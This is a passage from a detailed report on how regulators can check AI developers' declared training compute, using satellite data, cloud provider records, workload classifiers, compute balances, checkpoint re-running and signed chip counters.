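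Satellites can also miss small facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s. The classifier they rely on found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. Yet 3,000 H100s, drawing about 4 MW, could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months at a site too small for this method to find. The same chips would need more than two and a half years to reach the American threshold of 10^26.

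### A disputed gigawatt

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported his forecast that it would reach 1.5 GW by April. Epoch AI disagreed the next day. Tom's Hardware reported Epoch AI's finding that the site had about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run the advertised 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May.

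SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, later supported Epoch AI's doubts. It describes the first cluster as having about 110,000 processors and 210 MW. Epoch AI's page about the site, *Colossus 2*, now gives 239 MW of IT power for January, 490 MW for April and 946 MW for June. Epoch AI's May forecast was therefore slightly early too, unless one counts cooling and other overheads, which would take the site's total past a gigawatt in June.

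The revised figures depend on the filing. Epoch AI believes the filing's megawatts refer to AI servers alone, and each of its three estimates equals the filing's cumulative server power multiplied by Epoch's standard overhead of 1.14. The physical evidence provides a check for June, when the cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW, both within roughly 10% of the 946 MW derived from the filing. An auditor testing a company's statement should use the cooling and turbine estimates, because the 946 MW is partly based on what the company itself reported.

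### Why capacity gives only an upper bound

Epoch AI puts the peak speed of Colossus 2 at 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations a second. At 35% utilisation, the whole site could perform 10^25 operations in under four hours and about 6 × 10^27 in 90 days, so almost any lower total that a developer there declared could be true.

The same chips also answer users' requests, generate data and run experiments. Anthropic, the coding-tool company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and outsiders don't know how they divide it. The owner of a site may also not be the one using it. SpaceXAI owns the chips in the older Colossus 1, but according to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its capacity. An investigator therefore has to establish who was using a site on the dates of the training run.

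Even a developer with its own chips uses only some of them to train any one model. Erben and colleagues note that Meta announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384, fewer than 5% of that number. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of the research and development computing budget at each of three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Those budgets exclude the computation for serving customers, so final runs are an even smaller share of all computing.

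The bound is most useful for clearing a small developer. If all the chips it could access could not have reached 10^25 FLOP during the relevant months, its low declaration is credible. But this conclusion depends on the investigator having found every chip. Developers can spread a run over several sites, and as of November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 78%.

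### Company accounts and chip shipments

Accounts show how much a company spent on computing. To convert this into GPU-hours, an investigator needs the price, which large customers negotiate privately. If a developer spent $100 million on computing at $2.50 per GPU-hour, it bought 40 million hours, but at $4 it bought 25 million. Offer documents for share sales tend to contain more detail than annual accounts, as SpaceX's did. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing costs when they went public, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #192* that Anthropic has also filed for a public listing, though with many numbers still blank. These documents are useful evidence because a developer has a motive to show investors a large computing base and the regulator a small training run, and it has to explain any conflict between the two.

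Other companies' accounts can help too. The research firm SemiAnalysis used the order book of Solaris, a listed company that rents out gas turbines, to work out that xAI had reserved about 1,140 MW. Only about 400 MW was serving xAI at the time, so the capacity in an order book can far exceed the electricity in use.

Nvidia and its rivals often don't publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates chip shipments from financial reports and analysts' estimates, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains. Growth in such estimates depends on the unit used. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, the combined estimated capacity for running AI agents of all chips sold by mid-2026 was 4.6 times that of chips sold by a year earlier, but their combined peak 8-bit speed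 was only 2.6 times as high. The agent measure gives weight to memory and to the links between chips, whereas a training estimate needs the peak speed.

Shipment data are good evidence of who owns AI chips but poor evidence of where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Much of the rest probably belongs to identifiable firms, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each. Smuggling adds to the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 report whose lowest estimate of chips diverted to China is 290,000. Scher and Thiergart still consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few firms make the chips and several small sites can work together as one data centre.

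### Published model details

Papers, model cards and downloadable weights often supply the inputs to one of the two formulas. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but the weights don't reveal the number of training tokens, so an outsider has to accept the developer's statement. The published statement is still worth comparing with the declaration, since the developer wrote it for a different audience and perhaps before considering the threshold.

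When it has enough information, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model and its data, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. It typically assumes 30% to 50% for large runs. Other missing details can add much more uncertainty than the utilisation guess. For example, MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model for a week on one chip but didn't give the number format, which leaves an uncertainty of up to a factor of 4.

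Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a confidence level, based on the least certain of its compute, parameter and dataset figures. Each level corresponds to a 90% range, and the last column here applies those ranges to the EU threshold.

| Label | 90% range | Typical basis | Lowest estimate whose whole range is above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Developer reported the details, or only utilisation is missing | 3 × 10^25 |
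| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Several details are ambiguous | 1 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Training time and hardware inferred from credible ranges | 3.1 × 10^26 |

A model with a speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold, could therefore still fall below it. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of this kind of evidence, since it relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and training duration.

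### Reading benchmark scores backwards

If a developer publishes nothing about size or hardware, its model's test scores may still be public. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so an estimator can fit a curve to models whose compute is known and then read an unknown model's compute from its score. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each of many benchmarks. In its simplest form, with S as the share of questions answered correctly and C as training compute:

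S = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

The constants a and b come from the known models. Turning the equation round gives the estimate:

log₁₀ C = (ln(S ÷ (1 − S)) − a) ÷ b

Epoch AI then checks whether leaving out some of the scores changes the result, and combines the result with what it knows about the developer's hardware. It used this method to fill in compute figures for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a study of Chinese compute trends.

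The curve flattens near the top, where small differences in score imply large differences in compute. On a benchmark where ten times the compute raises the score from 50% to 88%, moving from 50% to 51% implies about 5% more compute, but moving from 97% to 98% implies about 60% more. Using many benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Better training methods distort the estimate more, because they shift the whole curve. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks despite using less training compute in total. OpenAI had focused on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold for the same performance. On a curve fitted to older models, an honest developer that used 9 × 10^24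 FLOP could therefore appear to have used 9 × 10^25. This tenfold difference is as large as the gap Erben and colleagues would treat as evidence of non-compliance.

Analysts can limit the error by fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency, as Epoch AI did for the leading models of 2024. This requires recent models with known compute, and frontier developers seldom publish their compute figures. Using earlier benchmark-based estimates to fill the gap would be circular, so Epoch AI marks them for exclusion from studies of how compute affects scores.

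Distillation also makes the method overestimate compute, because some of the smaller model's score comes from the teacher's training, which isn't counted. Models can also score lower than their compute would predict. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best models from rival companies.

A surprising score is therefore a reason to ask about teacher models, synthetic data and post-training. It is weak evidence that a declaration is false, because a better method can produce the same score as hidden compute.

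### The closed models of 2026

For a closed model, whose developer keeps its weights and training details private, the best public estimates combine several of these methods. Based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Assuming 16-bit numbers and 35% utilisation, the low ends of these ranges give about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends about 4.9 × 10^26. The estimate is precise enough to place the model above the EU threshold, but a regulator could not use it to question a declaration of 2 × 10^26.

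An outsider can attempt the same for a 2026 model if they know where and when the developer trained it. Epoch AI's database gives the capacity of many likely sites, though rental deals often hide who uses them. A model's price and speed are also clues to its size, since larger models cost more to run and usually answer more slowly. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* describes how estimators have used both to approximate the size of closed models. Neither shows how many tokens the model trained on, and a developer can change its prices for commercial reasons.

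In autumn 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models after pre-training, which is a new kind of evidence. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It follows pre-training compute more closely than benchmark scores do. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though they are almost three years apart, which suggests that most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. These perplexity figures would not reflect the compute used in post-training. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens, so an investigator could not safely compare OpenAI's numbers with another developer's.

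## Checking the figure against suppliers' records

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider keeps its own records to bill the developer and maintain the machines. These records therefore exist whether or not a regulator asks about training compute. Unlike satellite images or company accounts, they can show which customer had which chips and for how long.

### What a cloud provider can see

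In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies and interviews with six providers to study what data large and small cloud companies collect.

| Record | Use to an investigator | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Who rented the chips | Yes | Much of it |
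| Billing: type and number of chips, hours | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster: power use, traffic between machines | Which machines worked together, and roughly how hard | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing the work, usually at a cost in speed |
| Machine: activity of each chip and its memory | How much computation the chips did | Some providers do | Only by changing the work, usually at a cost in speed |
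| Content: code, data, model settings | Exactly what the customer ran | No, by design | – |

Billing records are the best starting point because they give the first two inputs of the hardware-based formula, the number of chips and the time, from a source other than the developer. They also narrow the search, since few customers rent the roughly 3,700 H100s needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation.

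The layout of the network shows which of those chips could have worked on the same model. Large training runs need fast links between machines, so 4,000 chips on one fast network are more likely to be a training cluster than four separate groups of 1,000. Records of data entering and leaving the cluster can also show whether machines elsewhere took part.

Some providers can also measure the work itself, using counters built into the chips. These readings are more precise than billing records, but they include recomputation, which the Commission excludes. If an honest developer's chips repeated the whole forward pass, the counters could show 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP against a declared 8.7 × 10^24, so an investigator should ask about recomputation before treating the difference as a discrepancy. Power readings are a poor substitute for counters. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson,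 Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak bound on the total number of operations.

### Telling training from other work

A bill for a million GPU-hours doesn't show what the customer used them for. Heim and colleagues expect large-scale pre-training to be recognizable because it occupies thousands of chips at once, keeps them working at a fairly constant rate, produces regular traffic between machines, and exchanges little data with the internet. Serving a model to users requires a steady exchange of data with the internet, and the workload usually rises and falls with demand.

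Under one proposal, a provider would first list the few types of cluster it offers that are large enough for frontier training, then run known workloads on them to learn the pattern each workload produces. Customers would state what they intend to do. Software would compare the actual pattern with that statement, and staff would follow up doubtful cases.

The software will make mistakes. Earlier classifiers identified AI workloads with about 95% accuracy, but mostly on jobs the researchers ran themselves, which were less varied than those on a commercial cloud would be. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

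Newer results are better. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used routine readings such as power, temperature and memory use, which a provider can collect without slowing the machine. Its classifier was right 98.2% of the time across nine types of GPU and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reached 97% accuracy with a sensor on the power supply of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip.

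Accuracy fell when the researchers disguised the training. In their hardest cases, Rahman and Tajdari detected 43% of it, and Gargiulo and Kulp detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model. An additional rule raised Gargiulo and Kulp's rate to at least 98%. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on one H200, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

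These rates would be hard to manage in a large data centre. If each of 16,000 chips had its own monitor, and each monitor raised false alarms as often as Kimpson's did, there would be about 1,800 false alarms an hour. A provider would have to combine the readings and judge whole jobs. That may well be easier, but none of these studies tested more than eight GPUs together. False alarms are also a bigger problem when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 large workloads are undeclared training. A classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would probably catch all 10, but it would also wrongly flag about 30 others.

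Even a perfect classifier could not determine which compute counts towards the threshold. The Commission counts synthetic data generation as training compute, but it looks much like serving users because both involve only the forward pass. Reinforcement learning alternates between producing answers and updating the model. An investigator can use the provider's readings to identify the kind of computation, but needs the developer's records to find out what it was for.

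### Finding every customer and cluster

Good records from one cloud provider are of limited use if the developer also rented chips elsewhere, perhaps through a subsidiary. Know-your-customer rules, which come from banking, require a business to verify who its clients are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the United States apply these rules to firms that provide computing power.

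Under their scheme, providers would verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of compute, keep records, look for fraud and report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. The threshold would be a total number of operations, which providers can work out from the chip-hours they already bill. The government would revise it as training became more efficient. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers may also need to investigate a customer's beneficial owners, the people or companies that ultimately control it. This would help an investigator connect several accounts to one developer.

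Providers would also have to share information to catch a customer that uses several of them. Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on how to do this within antitrust law. Antitrust is a real concern in such a small market, because rival clouds that exchange customers' usage data also learn about each other's sales and spare capacity. Providers would avoid the problem by reporting separately to the regulator.

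Developers that buy their own chips would not appear in a cloud's customer records, so Erben and colleagues suggest that chip vendors disclose large sales to help regulators map who owns the main clusters. The cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 would also have helped, but they would have covered only clusters above 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or half as many at their 8-bit peak. A cluster of 16,000 H100s would have been well below that threshold, although it could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks at 35% utilisation.

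Few of these ideas have become law:

| Measure | Who reports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting for data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Data-centre operators | Law, with first reports due in 2024; covers power and data traffic, not customers' training runs |
| US identification of foreign cloud customers | Cloud providers | Proposed by the Commerce Department in early 2024 |
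| US reporting of foreign customers' large training runs | Cloud providers | Ordered in 2023; order revoked in January 2025 |
| US reporting of very large clusters | Cluster owners | Ordered in 2023; order revoked in January 2025 |
| Customer records under California's SB 1047 | Cluster operators | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Know-your-customer rules for domestic AI developers | Cloud providers | Researchers' proposal |
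| Disclosure of large chip sales | Chip vendors | Researchers' proposal |

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not by itself end the American proposal on foreign customers, because the proposal also rested on a January 2021 executive order about cyberattacks. An investigator should check whether the Commerce Department has since adopted or withdrawn the proposal.

### The compute balance

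A compute balance subtracts all of a cluster's declared uses from its total capacity to find how much is unexplained. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe in their work on international agreements, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets inspectors check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. They caution that this last step is difficult with most methods of classifying workloads.

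Suppose a customer rents 16,000 H100s for 90 days. The investigator starts with the capacity in the provider's contract and bills, which is 16,000 × 90 × 24, or 34.56 million GPU-hours. The next step is to subtract each use for which there is evidence:

| Entry | GPU-hours, millions | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 34.56 | Contract and bills |
| Declared training run | 7.00 | Job records, network traffic |
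| Serving users | 18.00 | Outside traffic, tokens billed to users |
| Experiments | 5.00 | Job records, with the size and length of each job |
| Downtime | 2.00 | Fault and maintenance logs |
| Unexplained remainder | 2.56 | – |

The investigator then converts the relevant hours into FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the declared run used about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1.3 × 10^24 below the EU threshold. The remaining hours could supply about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP at the same utilisation. If the developer had used them all on the same model, the true total would be 1.19 × 10^25. About 1.03 million GPU-hours, or 40% of the remaining hours, would be enough to reach the threshold. Even if the remaining hours ran at only 20% utilisation, using all of them would take the total just past the threshold.

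A remainder of this size has many innocent explanations. The customer may have reserved chips that stood idle between jobs, or run short tests that nobody logged. The investigator should ask for an account of the missing hours, starting with any period in which thousands of connected chips have no recorded use.

A small remainder doesn't prove the developer was honest either, because a developer can record training hours under another heading. Moving 1.03 million hours into "serving users" would inflate that entry by only about 6%. The same number of hours is about a fifth of the "experiments" entry, but the boundary between an experiment and an early stage of the final model can be unclear. The investigator therefore needs to check the largest entries even when the remainder is small. For the hours spent serving users, the investigator can compare the number of tokens billed with the number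 the chips should have been able to produce in that time.

### Judging the remainder against measurement error

Nuclear inspectors use a similar balance to look for missing plutonium and enriched uranium. They add the material a plant received to its opening stock, then subtract what it shipped and its closing stock. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for". In a plant that handles material in bulk, the difference is rarely zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material stays in the pipes. Inspectors compare the difference with the expected measurement error and with the smallest quantity that would matter, which the agency puts at 8 kg for plutonium.

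A 5% error in total hours is 1.73 million GPU-hours, more than the 1.03 million that matter in the example above. If 5% is the standard error of the balance and errors are normally distributed, an honest customer would show a remainder of at least 2.56 million hours about 7% of the time. That is too often to treat the remainder alone as evidence of a false declaration.

The same assumptions show how much hidden training the balance could reliably detect. If the investigator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the alarm should sound at 1.645 standard errors, or 2.84 million hours. To have a 95% chance of setting it off, the hidden work must be another 1.645 standard errors above that level:

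smallest detectable amount ≈ 3.29 × standard error = 3.29 × 1.73 million ≈ 5.7 million GPU-hours

At 35% utilisation this is about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, four-fifths the size of the declared run. A balance this imprecise can test a declaration of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP or less, because the developer would then have to hide at least 7.1 × 10^24 to exceed 10^25. Detecting the 1.03 million hours that matter here would require reducing the standard error to about 310,000 hours, or 0.9% of capacity.

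Better records can reduce the error considerably. Billing systems should measure total capacity much more precisely than 5%, so most of the uncertainty lies in how the provider divides the hours among different uses. If each of the four uses has its own independent 5% error, the errors partly cancel and combine to about 1 million hours. The remainder is then 2.5 times the error, and measurement error no longer convincingly explains it. But if the errors share a cause, such as software that undercounts active hours in every job, they won't cancel. An investigator should therefore find out how the provider produced each entry before choosing an error rate.

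Large nuclear plants have the same difficulty. A plant that processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a 1% error would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times the amount that matters, so inspectors supplement the balance with seals and cameras. Unlike compute auditors, they can also weigh the remaining plutonium again. A used GPU-hour leaves only records, so an investigator should start by asking the provider to preserve its logs before routine deletion removes them.

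### Where suppliers' records fall short

A developer may spread a run over several providers, for commercial reasons or to make each part look small. Each provider then has an accurate record of only its own share. Heim and colleagues recommend standard reports that a regulator can add together. They also advise providers to estimate how fast a customer can compute, as well as its total compute, because a customer with enough chips to cross a threshold within months deserves attention even if it leaves before then. Adding the reports works only if each provider can recognise training on its own machines, which Rahman and Tajdari describe as the main purpose of their classifier. The investigator can also compare the providers the developer names with the payments in the developer's accounts.

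Developers that own their data centres are harder to check because the bills, job records and fault logs all come from the company under investigation. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator in control of both hardware and software could invent its chip readings, or replay old ones from permitted work. Heim and colleagues would apply the same record-keeping duties to a company's internal cloud, which would make the records more uniform but no more independent. A cloud provider with a financial stake in the developer poses a milder version of this problem. Unless a developer's own chips can produce signed statements of what they ran, the remaining outside evidence is the chip maker's delivery records and the site's electricity use, which give only an upper bound on the compute used.

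Location is a further obstacle. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Even if EU law clearly allowed the AI Office to demand records from cloud providers, it would often have to enforce that power abroad or rely on another government, most likely that of the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for the data and offer it as proof of compliance. This would also ease the providers' confidentiality concerns, since the developer would have agreed to the disclosure. But the developer would still choose which accounts to disclose, so the AI Office should ask each provider to send its records directly and to confirm that they cover every account the developer controls.

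## Evidence from the chips and the training run itself

Bills and job logs are only as reliable as the company that keeps them, so researchers have looked for evidence that comes directly from the chips or the training process and is hard to fake. Most of these researchers are concerned with treaties between rival states, in which a government might tamper with the hardware. A regulator checking a company faces a less capable opponent and can sometimes accept a weaker method.

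### Two separate claims

A developer that declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP claims that its training run was that size and, usually implicitly, that no other run took place on the same machines or elsewhere. Baker and colleagues organise their work on international agreements around the distinction between these two claims. They split the second claim in two, because an inspector has to account for all the work in known data centres and also rule out hidden ones.

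Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, network taps that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully built, should verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to get past all six. The layers that depend on people need the least preparation, though their effectiveness is unclear. They expect that a cheat could still get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

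### Re-running part of the training

During a long run, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameter values, or weights, so they can resume after a fault. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes how an inspector could use them. The developer first commits to its training data with hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The inspector later picks a few stretches between checkpoints, and the developer hands over the weights and data for only those stretches. The inspector repeats the training and checks that it leads from one checkpoint to the next.

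Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, ties this idea to the hardware:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its settings, the order of the data and regular checkpoints, and gives the inspector hashes of it.
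3. The inspector examines a random sample of chips and asks for the transcript that explains each recorded hash.
4. The two sides re-run selected stretches on a small cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection.

If W₁ is the checkpoint at the end of a stretch and W₂ is the inspector's result, the stretch passes when the distance between them is below a tolerance ε:

‖W₁ − W₂‖ < ε

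A verified transcript contains the model's architecture and every batch of data, so the inspector can count the parameters and tokens and put those numbers into the parameter-based formula without relying on the developer's word for either.

The number of stretches to check depends on how much of the record is false, and hardly at all on the length of the run. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the standard formula for n random checks when a share p of the records is false:

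probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of records are false, an inspector who checks 3,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A compute declaration near the threshold needs far fewer checks. In the earlier compute balance, mislabelling 1.03 million of the 34.56 million GPU-hours was enough to hide a run above 10^25 FLOP. That is 3% of the total, so about 100 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The balance, with its 5% error, could not reliably detect so small an amount. This assumes that the records cover every hour and that checking a false record always exposes it.

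If the checkpoints divide the work into 10,000 equal stretches, 100 checks repeat 1% of it. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. The checkpoints also need a lot of storage. Each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill tens of petabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for scientific research, reduces this by committing to all the checkpoints of one epoch (a full pass through the data) with a single hash, then keeping only the stretches drawn for checking. A large language model may train on most of its data only once, so its developer would have to divide the run into shorter periods to save as much storage.

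Researchers have defeated some of the early schemes for proving how a model was trained. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed stronger tests. These require the developer to commit in advance to the random seed used in training. They also use the fact that a model temporarily fits recent training examples too closely, which reveals whether particular data went into the run. In the paper's experiments, the tests caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from the earlier literature. They may not catch new attacks, however, and Shavit acknowledges that nobody has yet found a provably secure method.

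A developer could also commit to its settings and the order of its data before training starts, when it doesn't yet know which weights the chips will record. This is harder for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data as it trains. *SciCheck* raises the related objection that some researchers search for the best training procedure as they go, so they can't commit to one beforehand.

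### When honest results don't match

An inspector can repeat a stretch of training correctly and still get slightly different weights. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, the total stays at 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 then gives 101.

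*DiFR* (2025) lists several factors that change the order of calculations when a model answers users, including the type of GPU, the software version and the number of requests the server handles together. In a mixture-of-experts model, other requests can also affect which sub-networks process a given token. *Hawkeye* (2026) likewise argues that an exact match is too strict a test when an auditor repeats a GPU's work on an ordinary processor, because a correct computation may fail it.

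The small differences accumulate from step to step in training, which is one reason to re-run short stretches instead of the whole run. The inspector still has to choose a tolerance ε that is large enough for honest developers to pass but small enough to leave a dishonest one little room to alter the record. One practical way to choose it is to repeat the same stretch several times on different machines and set ε just above the largest difference between the results.

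Cankaya would remove the need for a tolerance by recording everything that affects rounding: the chip model, the exact weights, the software, how the work is divided among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes while a model is serving users. With this information, Cankaya's emulator reproduced the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small language model. The emulator is an unoptimised proof of concept for inference (running a finished model) and is still far from reproducing a training run across thousands of chips.

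Developers may also refuse to bring their weights to a shared cluster. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the weights or data, but they are slow to generate. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At 40% utilisation, the forward pass would take less than half a second, so the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long. Proving a training step would also require proving the backward pass.

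### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's scheme requires inspectors to examine enough chips to find at least one that took part in a large run. The number of chips to examine in each period, s, is:

s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × M ÷ T

q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M))

Here p is the desired chance of detection, M the length of the inspection period in days and T the length of the run in days. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, C the number of chips the developer owns, and f the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day. The first part of q is the smallest share of the chips that could have done the work, and the second is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot during the period.

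A developer with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of about 10^25 FLOP in a year using 314 of them at full speed, or 0.31% of the total. With one snapshot every ten days on average and monthly inspections, 95% of those chips would have at least one snapshot when inspected, so q is about 0.3%. A 90% chance of detection then requires 771 chip inspections a year, or about 63 every 30 days.

Those figures are too low for a run that only just crosses the threshold. A snapshot from the first H operations isn't incriminating, because the developer could have stopped there, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H operations. To cover runs of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to halve H and examine about twice as many chips.

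Shavit assumed that there were 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year. Monitoring runs of this size would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Staffing therefore looks manageable, but the chips would first need to have the logging firmware.

### Signed reports from the chips

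In attestation, hardware produces a signed record of what it is or has run. When a chip starts up, it hashes its firmware and signs the hash with a private key stored in the chip. The checker uses the manufacturer's public key to confirm that a genuine chip produced the signature, then compares the hash with that of the approved firmware.

Confidential computing uses attestation to show a customer which software is running, while encrypting the customer's data. Some versions are already common because companies want them for security. This kind of attestation can't verify total FLOP unless the software also counts operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. An auditor should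 check what the chips in a particular cluster support.

A signed count of operations would be more useful. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three ways to produce one. The cheapest is to adapt existing counters. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were designed for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a dishonest operator, though suitable for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate. A second design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which lets the chip work only until an authorised allowance runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but no single protective boundary would surround them.

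The third design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee that Petrie and colleagues propose. A second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure sits between the AI chip and everything else, and can monitor all data and instructions that pass in or out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the key that signs the reports. The processors on different chips can combine their counts into a statement such as "this model used less than 10^25 FLOP" without revealing the exact figure. The processors could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a run once it exceeds a set size, but a regulator that only wants to check declarations doesn't need this feature.

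An auditor would still have to interpret any signed count because, like the unsigned counters that some cloud providers read, it would include recomputation and other work that the Commission excludes. The auditor would also have to know which chips worked on the same run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between chips in a way that also proves which ones are connected.

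Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work began in 2026, the mechanisms would reach that point between about 2031 and 2034.

### Trusting the chip designer

A valid signature proves that a particular chip produced the report, but the report's accuracy still depends on the company that designed the chip, issued its key and wrote its firmware. Shavit mentions that a chip maker and a developer could collude to build in a way to switch off the logging. This risk matters most when the two have financial ties or are the same company. Google trains models on chips it designs, so a signed report from those chips would not be independent of Google.

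Published chip designs help somewhat. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware. Outsiders can read the design, but they also need to know that the factory followed it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to check this, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

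One proposed system does not require the developer and the inspector to trust the same processor. A gateway on the cables entering and leaving a data centre hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector. A passive splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the developer an identical copy of what the inspector receives, so the developer can confirm that no secrets are leaking. The developer stores the traffic, and the inspector can later pick hashes at random and demand the matching data. With 3,200 of these challenges, the inspector would detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence.

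Cankaya's working paper extends this to re-running the computation. At least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party, repeat the work in an isolated room. They release a result only if all their outputs match. Each trusted computer can hand the heavy arithmetic to ordinary AI chips without giving them the developer's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't just return it.

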